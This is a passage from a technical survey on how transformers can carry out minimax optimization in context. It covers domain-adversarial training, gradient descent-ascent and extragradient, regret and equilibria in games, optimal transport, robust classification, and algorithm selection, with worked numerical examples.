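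A transformer can take each of these steps in one layer. One linear head updates v, with score $y_j-x_j^\top w-z_j^\top v$ and value $z_j$, and another updates w, with score $z_j^\top v$ and value $x_j$. ReLU attention needs four heads. For five inputs and ten instruments, a column needs 33 entries, compared with 78 in the construction of Liang and colleagues, because it holds the vector v in place of the matrix Θ. (These counts are derived from the formulas above and appear in neither paper.) However, the smaller construction converges more slowly. In the four-example case, each layer multiplies the error by about 0.87, compared with about 0.71 for the updates of Liang and colleagues, which halve the error roughly every two layers.

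Even ordinary regression has a minimax form. *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (Beznosikov, Kormakov and colleagues, 2026) treats the predictions as separate variables and adds a maximising variable that forces them to equal Xw. The paper uses this form because it separates the loss from the data matrix, whose features are spread over several devices. For ridge regression, the result is again a block linear system.

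### Domain-adversarial training

Importance weighting fails when some target inputs could never occur in the source. The 2016 domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) instead learns features with similar distributions in both populations. It adds a label classifier to the contest between feature extractor and discriminator described in the first section.

Hataya and colleagues use small networks for this. The classifier and the discriminator share K features and have separate output weights:

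$$
\Lambda(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,r(u_k^\top x),\qquad \Delta(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K v_k\,r(u_k^\top x),
$$

where r is a smooth activation function. The objective is

$$
\min_{u,w}\max_v\; L(u,w)-\lambda\,\Omega(u,v).
$$

L is the classifier's loss on the labelled source examples. Ω is the discriminator's loss, averaged separately over source inputs, which it should classify as 0, and target inputs, which it should classify as 1. Maximising −λΩ over v makes the discriminator accurate. Minimising the whole expression over u favours features that make the discriminator inaccurate but still allow good label predictions.

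Setting the gradients to zero now gives nonlinear equations without a closed-form solution, and a saddle point may not exist. The transformer therefore imitates the iterative training of DANN:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u&\leftarrow\Pi\big(u-\eta\nabla_u(L-\lambda\Omega)\big),\\
w&\leftarrow\Pi\big(w-\eta\nabla_w L\big),\\
v&\leftarrow\Pi\big(v-\eta\lambda\nabla_v\Omega\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Π projects the parameters onto a set in which the lengths of w, v and each $u_k$ have fixed limits.

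These updates form a single loop, although Hataya and colleagues list a "dual-loop mechanism" among their contributions. All three gradients use the parameters from the previous update. In a nested loop, the discriminator would take several steps, or converge, before the features changed.

The difference matters. In the instrument game, if v moves all the way to its best value, 1 − w, before each step in w, then w goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 without overshooting. For DANN, taking J discriminator steps before each step of the other parameters would require 2(J + 1) layers, compared with two for a simultaneous update.

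### Two layers for one update

The theorem of Hataya and colleagues gives a transformer with 2L layers for L updates. Each update uses four blocks:

| Block | What it computes |
|---|---|
| First attention block | Λ(x) and Δ(x) for every token |
| First MLP | the derivatives of both losses with respect to these outputs |
| Second attention block | the gradient steps for u, w and v |
| Second MLP | the projection, and zeros in the working entries |

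The first attention block reverses the roles that data and parameters had in the earlier gradient steps. The query of column $i$ contains the input $x_i$, the keys contain $u_k$, and the values contain $w_k$ and $v_k$. Several ReLU heads together approximate $r(u_k^\top x_i)$, and attention multiplies the result by the output weight. Averaging over columns does not change the result because every column holds the same parameters. An MLP would be less suitable because computing $u_k^\top x_i$ requires multiplying entries of the same column, and a ReLU MLP can only approximate those products.

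The first MLP then computes a number $g_j$ for the classifier's loss, which is zero outside the source, and a similar number for the discriminator's loss, which is zero for the query. Hataya and colleagues' formula for the loss applies only to probabilities between 0 and 1, and its derivative grows without limit near the ends of that range. Λ and Δ can take any value, so the construction needs a sigmoid S between the output and the loss. With the sigmoid, the derivative is S(p) − y, the smooth function from logistic regression.

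The printed weights also mistakenly use the class label $y_j$ in both losses, which would train the discriminator to predict the class instead of the domain. The discriminator's loss should use the domain label $s_j-t_j$, the difference of the two marker rows, which is 0 for source tokens and 1 for target tokens. This correction doesn't change the size of the network.

In the second attention block, the label loss contributes the following gradient for $u_k$:

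$$
\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}} g_j\,w_k\,r'(u_k^\top x_j)\,x_j .
$$

For the gradient with respect to $u_k$, the value is $x_j$, and the heads approximate its coefficient as a function of $w_kg_j$ and $u_k^\top x_j$. For $w_k$, the value is $g_j$, and the heads approximate its coefficient, $r(u_k^\top x_j)$. The discriminator's gradients have the same form, and all the heads work in parallel, so one block can update all three sets of parameters.

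For an error of at most ε per update, the theorem allows on the order of 1/ε² heads, up to logarithmic factors, and MLPs with the same order of width plus a constant for the projection. This notation omits the number of features, K. The error estimate in the proof contains a factor of √K, so each feature needs about K/ε² heads, or K²/ε² in total. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is a million heads, ignoring constants. The storage requirement is much smaller, since a column has K(d + 2) + d + 8 entries, which is 50 for ten features of two-dimensional inputs.

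The theorem requires an activation function with four continuous derivatives, because the heads have to approximate r′ as well as r. This excludes ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero. It also excludes ELU, which Hataya and colleagues use in their DANN baseline, because its second derivative jumps.

Three details remain to fill in before the transformer can go from a prompt to a prediction:

- *The projection.* For the last MLP, the proof says only "By assumption, such a block exists." A ReLU MLP can only approximate the projection onto these balls, but limits on the individual coordinates would make it exact.
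- *The starting point.* The prompt has zeros where the parameters go, and zero is a useless start. If all features begin with the same parameters, they receive the same gradients and stay identical. An extra layer can write a different starting vector for each feature, taken from the transformer's weights.
- *The prediction.* After 2L layers, the columns hold the final parameters, but the query's y entry is still zero. One more attention block has to compute Λ at the query.

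With these additions, L updates take 2L + 2 layers. Hataya and colleagues trained their DANN baseline for 10,000 iterations, which would take about 20,000 layers. Their transformer has eight layers, enough for three updates, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it trains a DANN internally.

### Imitating the updates and reaching a saddle point

The theorem is about a set number of updates, and more updates need not bring the parameters closer to a saddle point. The product from the first section, now written f(x, y) = xy, is enough to show this. Gradient descent-ascent gives

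$$
x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x .
$$

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step leads to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the saddle point. Beznosikov and colleagues explain that the distance grows because each step is perpendicular to the direction of the saddle point. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so after 100 steps the distance is $1.01^{50}\approx 1.64$.

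A smaller step size slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. The eigenvalues of M are i and −i, and |1 − ηi| exceeds 1 for every η > 0. The instrument game converged because its penalty on v gave its matrix eigenvalues with a positive real part. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, note that the method fails on every bilinear problem (one with only the $w^\top Bv$ term) if the step sizes are constant, never negative, or equal for the two sides.

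A very small DANN behaves in the same way. Suppose all source inputs are −1 and all target inputs are 1. Use a single feature, ux, and leave out the label loss. The discriminator's output is then uvx, and its loss is Ω = 2 ln(1 + e^(−uv)). The updates become

$$
u\leftarrow u-\eta c\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta c\,u,\qquad c=\frac{2\lambda}{1+e^{uv}} .
$$

Since c is always positive, every update moves the parameters away from the saddle point at u = v = 0, until they reach the boundary of the allowed set. The projection keeps them within the set but doesn't make them converge. Hataya and colleagues' theorem covers this case, and a transformer that imitates DANN accurately will spiral outwards too. In a full DANN, the label loss also acts on the features and may or may not stop the spiral.

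### Extragradient and negative steps

The extragradient method evaluates the gradient twice per update. It first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the gradient found at the trial point. For the objective xy, a trial step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient there moves x from 1 to 0.99 and y from 0 to 0.1, so the squared distance from the origin falls from 1 to 0.9901.

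In general, each update on xy multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 − η² + η⁴. After 100 updates, the distance is 0.61 with η = 0.1 but would be less than a millionth with η = 0.71, so progress is slow only because the step is small. *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor, with the step size scaled by the coupling strength, to analyse the method on all bilinear problems.

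We can derive the size of a transformer that runs extragradient from Hataya and colleagues' theorem, though they don't construct one and the derivation isn't a published result. Extragradient evaluates the gradient twice per update, and each evaluation takes two layers, so an update takes four. The columns also need K(d + 2) more entries for a second copy of the parameters. The first two layers move this copy to the trial point. The next two evaluate the gradient there and apply it to the original parameters, and the last MLP resets the copy. Including the layers for the starting point and the prediction, L updates take 4L + 2 layers, so 100 updates take 402 layers, compared with 202 when each update evaluates the gradient once. For quadratic objectives, where a gradient takes one layer, extragradient needs two layers per update.

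Shugart and Altschuler made gradient descent-ascent converge on bilinear problems without the extra gradient by using step sizes that alternate in sign. On the objective xy with a step size of 0.1, x first takes a normal step while y takes a backward one, moving the point from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1). Then the two swap roles, and the point moves to (0.99, 0). A single step may increase the distance to the solution at (0, 0), but each pair of steps always multiplies it by 0.99.

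| Method on xy, step 0.1 | Distance after 100 updates | Distance after 100 gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Steps of alternating sign | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A transformer needs nothing extra to alternate the signs of its steps, because each layer's value matrices already contain its step size. For a bilinear coupling B, a pair of steps of size h with opposite signs multiplies the error in w by $I-h^2BB^\top$, which is a Richardson step for the matrix $BB^\top$. Varying h from pair to pair gives the Chebyshev method from the section on linear systems. If $BB^\top$ has condition number κ = 100, this method reduces the error by a factor of 1,000 in 38 pairs, or 76 layers.

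Extragradient also benefits from a fixed schedule of step sizes. Wu and colleagues consider the worst case over all bilinear couplings up to a given strength, including very weak ones. With a constant step, the gradient's length after $T$ updates falls like $1/\sqrt T$. Their schedule improves this to nearly $T^{-2/3}$, and separate schedules for the trial step and the real step give nearly $1/T$, close to the best possible for any method that uses only gradients. Ignoring constants, reaching a gradient of length 0.01 would take about 10,000, 1,000 and 100 updates respectively. The schedules don't depend on the prompt, so pretraining could in principle store them in the weights.

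These guarantees don't carry over to DANN, because its objective is not bilinear. For objectives that are convex in one variable and concave in the other but have nonlinear gradients, Shugart and Altschuler need a different schedule, with random choices. Their guarantee for this schedule applies to the best iterate, not the last, so a transformer would also have to pick out the best one. DANN's objective is not even convex-concave, because its networks multiply parameters by each other.

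### How errors build up

Each pair of layers only approximates its update. The theorem bounds the error of a single update, compared with an exact update from the same point. But after the first update, the transformer and the exact algorithm are at different points, and even an exact update from each can move them further apart.

Hataya and colleagues state as a corollary that the transformer's prediction differs from DANN's by at most Lε after L updates, but they give no separate proof. The proof in their appendix covers only one update, and stacking the layers doesn't establish how the errors from successive updates combine. There is no sign of a later proof, though one may exist. In June 2025 the preprint still had only its first version, from May 2024, and the only other publication on record is at an ICML 2024 workshop.

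The general bound is easy to derive. Let δ be the largest error of one update, and let q be the largest factor by which an exact update can increase the distance between two points. The error $e_\ell$ in the parameters after ℓ updates then satisfies

$$
e_{\ell+1}\le q\,e_\ell+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L\le\delta\,(1+q+\dots+q^{L-1}).
$$

The projection doesn't affect this bound, because it never moves two points further apart. After 100 updates, the bound is as follows:

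| q | Example | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | strongly convex loss | 10δ |
| 0.995 | extragradient on xy, η = 0.1 | 79δ |
| 1 | convex loss | 100δ |
| 1.005 | gradient descent-ascent on xy, η = 0.1 | 129δ |
| 1.1 | non-convex loss | 138,000δ |

The errors add up linearly only when q = 1. Bai and colleagues prove this case for convex losses, where gradient descent with a small enough step never increases the distance between two points. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, old errors fade. Ching and colleagues use a lemma of this type in their construction. But Hataya and colleagues model their DANN transformer on Bai and colleagues' construction for two-layer networks, where the loss is not convex. Bai and colleagues say that the errors can then grow exponentially with the number of updates.

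Errors can reach the larger bounds. On the loss −½w², gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies w by 1.1 at every step, and errors that all have the same sign add up to 138,000δ. On xy, errors that always point away from the exact iterate add up to 129δ. Bounding the error of one update therefore doesn't prove that the total error grows linearly, even for the simplest minimax objective. In DANN, the total error can't exceed the diameter of the allowed set, but an error that large would make the prediction unrelated to the exact one.

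The corollary also leaves out the conversion from error in the parameters to error in the predictions. The same error in w changes Λ(x) more when the features r(uₖᵀx) are large. The corresponding bound by Bai and colleagues for convex losses includes the step size and the squared length of the inputs for a similar reason.

A weaker version of the corollary still holds. For any fixed L, a small enough δ makes the total error as small as desired, so some transformer of about this depth approximates L updates of DANN, but the construction makes it very wide. With q = 1.1 and L = 100, reducing the error bound from 138,000δ to what linear growth would give requires a δ about 1,400 times smaller. Since the number of heads grows like 1/δ², the construction would need about two million times as many heads, a factor that grows exponentially with L.

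## Which games, transport problems and robustness problems can be solved in context?

The DANN transformer computes both sides of its minimax problem in its layers. In other minimax problems the layers compute less, depending on where the opponent is. The opponent may be outside the network, in which case its moves reach the transformer only through the prompt. The layers may also compute the opponent's moves, or the opponent may act only during pretraining.

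### Games with an unknown payoff table

In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, paper beats rock for 1 point, rock beats scissors for 2, and scissors beats paper for 3. The loser loses as many points as the winner gains, so the game is zero-sum. If both players choose rock half the time, paper a third of the time and scissors a sixth of the time, every action earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is a saddle point of the expected payoff.

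A Markov game has several states, each with its own payoff table. The two players' actions determine the payoff and also influence the next state, so it can be worth losing points now to reach a better state. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers as Game Players*, let transformers play G episodes of an unfamiliar zero-sum Markov game, with H moves per episode. The transformer never receives the payoff tables. Its prompt contains the play so far, and its output is a set of probabilities for the next action. (By contrast, *NfgTransformer* (2024) describes a network that takes a game's whole payoff table as input.)

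In the decentralised version, each player has a separate transformer, which receives the states and that player's own actions and payoffs. The prompt omits the opponent's actions, which show up only through their effects. Shi and colleagues construct weights that carry out V-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each state and adjusts the action probabilities there according to the payoffs. Each new value depends on earlier ones, so the layers must compute them one after another. The construction's depth is of order GH times the number of layers needed for a division.

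In the centralised version, one transformer chooses the actions of both players. It carries out VI-ULCB, which keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each pair of actions and looks for an equilibrium of the game that these bounds define. To find it, the layers update both players' strategies with multiplicative weights. Each update multiplies an action's probability by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{payoff}}$, where the payoff is the average against the opponent's current strategy, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With S states, the transformer's depth is of order GHS.

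Pretraining is imitation in both versions. The transformer learns to predict the actions that V-learning or VI-ULCB takes in K sampled games. The guarantee concerns the equilibrium gap, which adds up what each player could gain by responding perfectly to the other's final strategy. For decentralised play, leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected gap is at most

$$
\sqrt{\frac{H^5S\max(A,B)}{G}}+GH^2S\sqrt{\frac{C}{K}} ,
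$$

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions and C measures how large the class of transformers is. The first term is the error of V-learning itself, which falls as the match gets longer. The second comes from imperfect imitation, and it grows with G because small deviations add up over a long match. If G doubles, K must at least quadruple to keep this term constant. The centralised bound has a similar second term, but its first term contains AB instead of max(A, B), so 25 instead of 5 when both players have five actions.

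Shi and colleagues tested this with transformers of two layers and four heads. In the decentralised test, each game was a random 5 × 5 payoff table played for 3,000 rounds. The models imitated EXP3, which is related to V-learning but handles only one state. After pretraining on 20 games, the models reduced the gap in new games about as EXP3 did. Models pretrained on only 10 games did worse. The centralised test, on Markov games with four states, gave similar results.

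The theorem doesn't explain this success. For G = 3,000 and K = 20, the second term of its bound is above 600 even if C is only 1, while the gap in these games can't exceed 1. The construction would also need thousands of layers, so the two-layer models must work in some other way.

### Why low regret on both sides leads to equilibrium

A player's regret is the difference between the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight and the total payoff that the player actually got. Let R be the payoff table for the row player, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the two players' strategies in round t. After T rounds, the regrets are

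$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{row:}\quad&\max_i\sum_t(Rq_t)_i-\sum_t p_t^\top Rq_t,\\
\text{column:}\quad&\sum_t p_t^\top Rq_t-\min_j\sum_t(p_t^\top R)_j .
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually got. With $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the average strategies, dividing by T leaves

$$
\max_i(R\bar q)_i-\min_j(\bar p^\top R)_j=\frac{\text{row regret}+\text{column regret}}{T}.
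$$

The left side is the equilibrium gap of the average strategies, which *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) calls exploitability. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

The strategies themselves need not converge. In matching pennies, the row player wins a point if two coins show the same side and loses a point otherwise. Suppose the row player shows heads, heads, tails, tails while the column player shows heads, tails, tails, heads. Both end with 0 points, and no fixed choice would have earned either player more, so both have zero regret. Each player's average strategy is half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium, although in every round one player could have gained by switching. This kind of cycling keeps gradient descent-ascent from converging, but it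 is not a problem when only the average strategies are needed.

In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint actions under which no player gains by committing to one fixed action in advance.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, propose training transformers directly for low regret. Their ideal training loss is the largest regret over all bounded sequences of losses, as if an adversary chose the sequence. This maximum is hard to compute, so they sample many sequences and give more weight to those with high regret. However, their main theorem about what training favours assumes that a single sequence is sampled at a time, which reduces the objective to the average squared regret on random losses.

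For one layer of linear attention, Park and colleagues prove that the global minimum of this loss is follow-the-regularised-leader, up to a final projection onto the allowed strategies. This algorithm picks the strategy that minimises total past loss plus a penalty. Here, training on random losses is enough to get an algorithm whose regret stays low even when an adversary chooses the losses.

Their theorem covers strategies in a ball. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, turn to probabilities over actions. One layer adds up the past loss vectors $\ell_s$ and plays

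$$
\pi_t=\text{softmax}\Big(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Big),
$$

which is the multiplicative-weights rule with a uniform start. With k = 0.45 and total losses of 2, 0 and 1 so far, the probabilities are about 20%, 49% and 31%. One layer is enough because the game supplies the loop. Every round adds a loss vector to the prompt, and the next forward pass takes the next step.

Park and Ozdaglar prove that, for some k of order 1/√T up to logarithms, this rule is a stationary point of the training loss, meaning that the gradient there is zero. They do not prove that training converges to the rule, but it came close in three runs from random starting weights, with three actions and 20 rounds. On average, moving 2.7% of the probability would have made the trained policies match the rule with k ≈ 0.45.

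Twenty rounds are too few to reach equilibrium. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with the same equilibrium as above, when both players used one-layer models, a player could still gain 0.083 per round by switching to one fixed action. The gain was 0.047 with two-layer models and 0.065 with four-layer models, compared with 0.111 for uniformly random play.

A stricter measure is swap regret, which compares a player's result with what it would have been if, say, they had played paper every time they played rock. When all players have low swap regret, their play leads to a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player can gain by deviating, even after learning which action it recommends to them. Park and Ozdaglar build a layer for this with one head per action, followed by a step that finds a distribution that the heads' combined output leaves unchanged. After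 20 rounds, the gap for this kind of deviation was 0.063 when the learned step size was multiplied by the number of actions, and 0.097 without that correction. The classical algorithm's gap was 0.062.

### Optimal transport

In its simplest form, optimal transport matches n points $x_i$ one to one with n points $y_j$ at the lowest total cost, where the cost $C_{ij}$ of pairing $x_i$ with $y_j$ is the squared distance between them. For example, if the $x$ points are 3 and 1 and the $y$ points are 2 and 1, the best matching pairs 3 with 2 and 1 with 1, for a total cost of 1. The other matching has a total cost of 5. On a line, the optimal matching pairs the smallest $x$ with the smallest $y$, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, so a method that solves this problem can also sort.

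Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of the total mass that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Every row and every column of P must sum to 1/n. A common method adds an entropy penalty, which makes the matching slightly blurred but much easier to compute, and enforces the sums with multipliers u and v:

$$
\min_P\max_{u,v}\;\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\,(C_{ij}+\lambda\ln P_{ij})-\sum_iu_i\Big(\sum_jP_{ij}-\frac1n\Big)-\sum_jv_j\Big(\sum_iP_{ij}-\frac1n\Big).
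$$

For given u and v, the best P has a formula,

$$
P_{ij}=\exp\Big(\frac{u_i+v_j-C_{ij}}{\lambda}-1\Big).
$$

Substituting it removes the minimisation and leaves the dual problem, a maximisation over the 2n numbers in u and v. The dual has no poor local maxima, and gradient ascent on it doesn't spiral as gradient steps can in a minimax problem. The gradient with respect to $u_i$ is 1/n minus the current sum of row i, so gradient ascent raises $u_i$ when too little mass leaves $x_i$.

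Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers*, shows that one softmax layer with two heads can take such a step. Since $-C_{ij}=2x_i^\top y_j-\|x_i\|^2-\|y_j\|^2$, the whole exponent is an inner product of two tokens, provided that they contain the squared lengths, some constants and the current u and v. The raw points don't include these numbers, so Daneshmand extends the prompt to 2d + 9 entries per token, some of them precomputed and some reserved as memory. Softmax supplies the exponential. An additional token with score 0 has the value −1/n, while the ordinary tokens have the value 1, so the first head returns

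$$
\frac{\sum_jP_{ij}-1/n}{\sum_jP_{ij}+1}.
$$

The numerator is minus the gradient, and the denominator acts as an adaptive step size. The second head does the same for the columns. In the example, with λ = 1 and u = v = 0, the row for the point 3 sums to 0.14 instead of 0.5. The head returns −0.31, and a step of size 1 raises that point's multiplier to 0.31.

The same weights take these steps for any n because the prompt includes −1/n. With 2,000 layers and λ = 0.005, the constructed transformer approximately sorted the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 as 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. It also approximately sorted a list of eight numbers.

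Accuracy improves with depth, though slowly. Daneshmand proves an error bound of order $n^{3/2}/\sqrt L$ for L layers, so halving the bound takes four times the depth. The bound applies to some layer up to L, not necessarily the last, and only if

$$
L\ge 64\,n^3\,r\,e^{3r/\lambda},
$$

where r measures the distance from the starting point to the solution. For n = 4, r = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁶ layers. A smaller λ sharpens the matching but raises the minimum depth exponentially. The proof also uses a step size that depends on n and r, so the accuracy guarantee doesn't hold for one set of weights at every n in the way the construction does.

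The standard method for this problem, Sinkhorn iteration, alternately rescales the rows and the columns to the required sums. Its iteration count grows like log(1/ε), whereas the depth in the theorem grows like 1/ε². Daneshmand notes that attention layers can't carry out Sinkhorn iteration directly, but his construction doesn't use the MLPs. Rescaling row i means subtracting λ ln(n·row sum) from $u_i$. A dummy token can recover the row sum, as in the kernel regression of Yan and colleagues, and an MLP can approximate the logarithm. A transformer with MLPs could therefore probably approximate Sinkhorn iteration, although Daneshmand doesn't pursue this.

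He also trained a 20-layer model to sort lists of seven numbers. Its attention patterns approached the correct matching layer by layer, and it also sorted lists of eight and nine fairly well. When he retrained the model without the extra prompt entries, the matching was much worse.

### Robust classification

An adversarial attack shifts an input slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who tamper with the context examples. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), the attacker leaves the examples clean and can move the query by a distance of up to ρ.

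Each task has two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The inputs in each class are Gaussian with covariance $U\Sigma U^\top$, and their mean is Uμ for one class and −Uμ for the other. Each task has a new rotation U, but μ and Σ are the same for all tasks. Adversarial pretraining minimises the loss under the worst permitted shift, averaged over T tasks, so all of the maximisation happens before the transformer is given a new prompt.

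The best classifier under attack predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, with

$$
w=U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=\rho .
$$

Without an attack, τ is zero. A stronger attack raises τ, which reduces the classifier's reliance on features that are weak but very regular, since a small shift can overturn them. For example, let μ = (3, 1), let Σ be diagonal with entries 3 and ¼, and let U be the identity. An attack with ρ ≈ 1.10 gives τ = 1:

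| Direction of w | Accuracy on clean queries | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), best without attack | 99.6% | 82.6% |
| (0.75, 0.8), best under attack | 98.8% | 91.3% |

The remaining step, done in context, is a linear solve. As the number of examples N grows, the average of $y_ix_i$ approaches Uμ and the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ approaches $U(\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top)U^\top$. Ridge regression on the labels with penalty τ then gives a w with the direction above, because the extra term $\mu\mu^\top$ changes only the length of w. The forward pass can therefore solve an ordinary ridge problem whose penalty reflects the attacks in pretraining, with no separate computation for the attacker.

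Kumano proves that if linear attention has depth at least r, there are weights for which the error under attack exceeds the best possible error by an amount of order 1/N. Here r is the dimension of the Krylov subspace generated by Σ and μ, which equals the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose directions μ has a component, so r is 2 in the example. The required depth doesn't depend on the condition number, because all tasks have the same eigenvalues and differ only by a rotation, so one polynomial with the right values at those r eigenvalues works for all of them.

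The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a test with 100-dimensional inputs and r = 10, ten layers essentially reached the optimum, but two layers came close.

The bound on the excess error becomes of order 1/√T + 1/N for weights that minimise the adversarial loss on T pretraining tasks. This assumes that training finds a global minimum. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers and r ≤ 2, when training changes just the last key-query matrix.

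Standard pretraining leads to the direction with τ = 0. If r is at least 2, the error of this direction under attack stays above the optimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. In the example above, this is the difference between 82.6% and 91.3%. If r = 1, the two directions coincide, so standard pretraining has no such excess error.

Making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy, and this too persists with unlimited data. Kumano trained six-layer softmax transformers to tell apart two classes of images that did not occur in pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The attacks changed compressed features of the images, not the pixels, so these figures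 don't measure the models' accuracy on altered pictures.

### How much of the problem the forward pass solves

| Problem | Where the opponent acts | What one forward pass computes |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised or low-regret play | outside, visible through payoffs or losses in the prompt | one side's next strategy |
| Centralised play | in the layers | both sides' next strategies |
| Optimal transport | in the layers, through a formula | an approximate solution of the whole problem |
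| Robust classification | in pretraining | a linear solve with a fixed penalty |

Only the transport construction computes an approximate saddle point from the data in one pass. The game players need many passes, and the equilibrium appears in the average of their strategies.

Whether the model adapts to a changed opponent depends on whether the change affects the prompt. In a game, a new opponent produces different payoffs, which enter the prompt and alter the next strategy. A stronger attack on the classifier doesn't change the clean examples in the prompt, so the penalty stays at its value from pretraining. If ρ rises from 1.10 to 2 in the example, the direction (0.75, 0.8) classifies 73.6% of the queries correctly, while the best direction for the new attack would reach 76.5%.

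## Can one transformer choose between algorithms?

The robust classifier applies the same ridge penalty to every prompt because the penalty is part of its weights. A transformer's weights can also encode several penalties, or several different procedures. The layers then run all of them on every prompt, in separate heads and rows, and a few more layers determine which result becomes the prediction. Bai and colleagues call this in-context algorithm selection. It lets one transformer handle prompts that require different methods, but it saves no computation because the unused procedures still run.

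### Comparing candidates on held-out examples

Statisticians often choose between two methods by setting some data aside, fitting both methods to the rest and checking which one predicts the held-out data better. Bai and colleagues build this procedure into a transformer. The marker row contains 1 for the examples used in fitting, −1 for the held-out examples and 0 for the query.

Take the prompt (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 5), 4 from the first section and hold out (3, 5):

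| Candidate | Slope from the first two examples | Prediction at x = 3 | Squared error there | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.6 | 7.8 | 7.84 | 10.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 1.86 | 5.57 | 0.33 | 7.43 |

The selected method is ridge regression, which predicts 7.43. If it had been fitted to all three examples, it would have predicted 7. Holding out the third example to choose the method meant that it could not be used to fit the slope.

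Suppose earlier layers have written both candidates' predictions for each column's x into that column. The selection then takes three more layers. Attention averages each candidate's loss over the held-out columns, which gives L₁ and L₂. For two candidates, an MLP can turn these into a weight for the first one:

$$
\omega=\sigma\Big(\frac{L_2-L_1}{2\gamma}+\frac12\Big)-\sigma\Big(\frac{L_2-L_1}{2\gamma}-\frac12\Big).
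$$

The weight ω is 1 if the first candidate's loss is lower by at least γ and 0 if it is higher by at least γ. Attention can multiply ω by a prediction if the query vector contains the column's own prediction, the key vectors contain ω and the value is 1. Every column holds the same ω, so averaging over the columns leaves the product unchanged.

With K candidates, the output is a weighted average of those whose held-out loss is within γ of the smallest. For a convex loss, its expected loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most γ plus twice the largest gap between a candidate's held-out loss and its expected loss. (The printed bound counts this gap only once. That is too little, because the held-out loss can be too low for the chosen candidate and too high for the best one.)

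For ridge regression with K penalties, Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer with depth of order log(1/ε) and order K heads can come within ε of such an average. The slowest solve determines the depth. With eigenvalues between 1 and 100, their earlier formula gave 1,383 layers for λ = 0 and 140 for λ = 10, so running both and selecting between them takes about 1,386 layers.

A choice of several penalties is useful when the noise varies from prompt to prompt, because the best λ is larger for noisier data. If the noise has one of K levels, the constructed transformer's error exceeds the best possible by a term of order $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$, so halving that term takes eight times as many examples.

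### Testing the data first

In the other mechanism of Bai and colleagues, the transformer computes a summary of the data and uses it to pick the method. In their example, it chooses between linear and logistic regression by checking whether every label is 0 or 1. To do this, it averages a function of the labels that has narrow peaks at 0 and 1. Each peak is a narrower version of the three-head ReLU combination that picks out a single token, so one attention layer with six heads produces both. The function averages 1 over the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, so the transformer returns the logistic prediction, and 0 over the labels 3, 5, 5, so it returns the least-squares prediction.

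This mechanism holds out no examples, so all of them contribute to the fit. But whoever designs the test must know in advance which property of the data distinguishes the cases.

### Importance weighting or adversarial features

Hataya and colleagues use a test of this kind to choose between importance weighting and the adversarial method, DANN. They can't compare the two on held-out target examples because the target inputs have no labels. They could instead use held-out source examples weighted by the density ratio, but only if that ratio exists, which is uncertain.

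Their rule is to use importance weighting if the source density is positive wherever the target density is, and DANN otherwise. The transformer first estimates the source density at each target input as the average of a Gaussian kernel over the source inputs. Call the estimates $p_i$. It then computes a soft minimum over the n′ target inputs,

$$
q=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{-\beta p_i},
$$

and compares q with a threshold δ. The comparison uses a ramp like the one for ω, so a q very close to δ leads to a blend of the two predictions.

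The soft minimum can be lower than the true minimum by up to ln(n′)/β. If 100 target inputs all have $p_i=0.3$, the soft minimum is 0.25 with β = 100 but −0.16 with β = 10. With β = 10, the test would therefore reject importance weighting for any positive threshold, even if the data overlap well.

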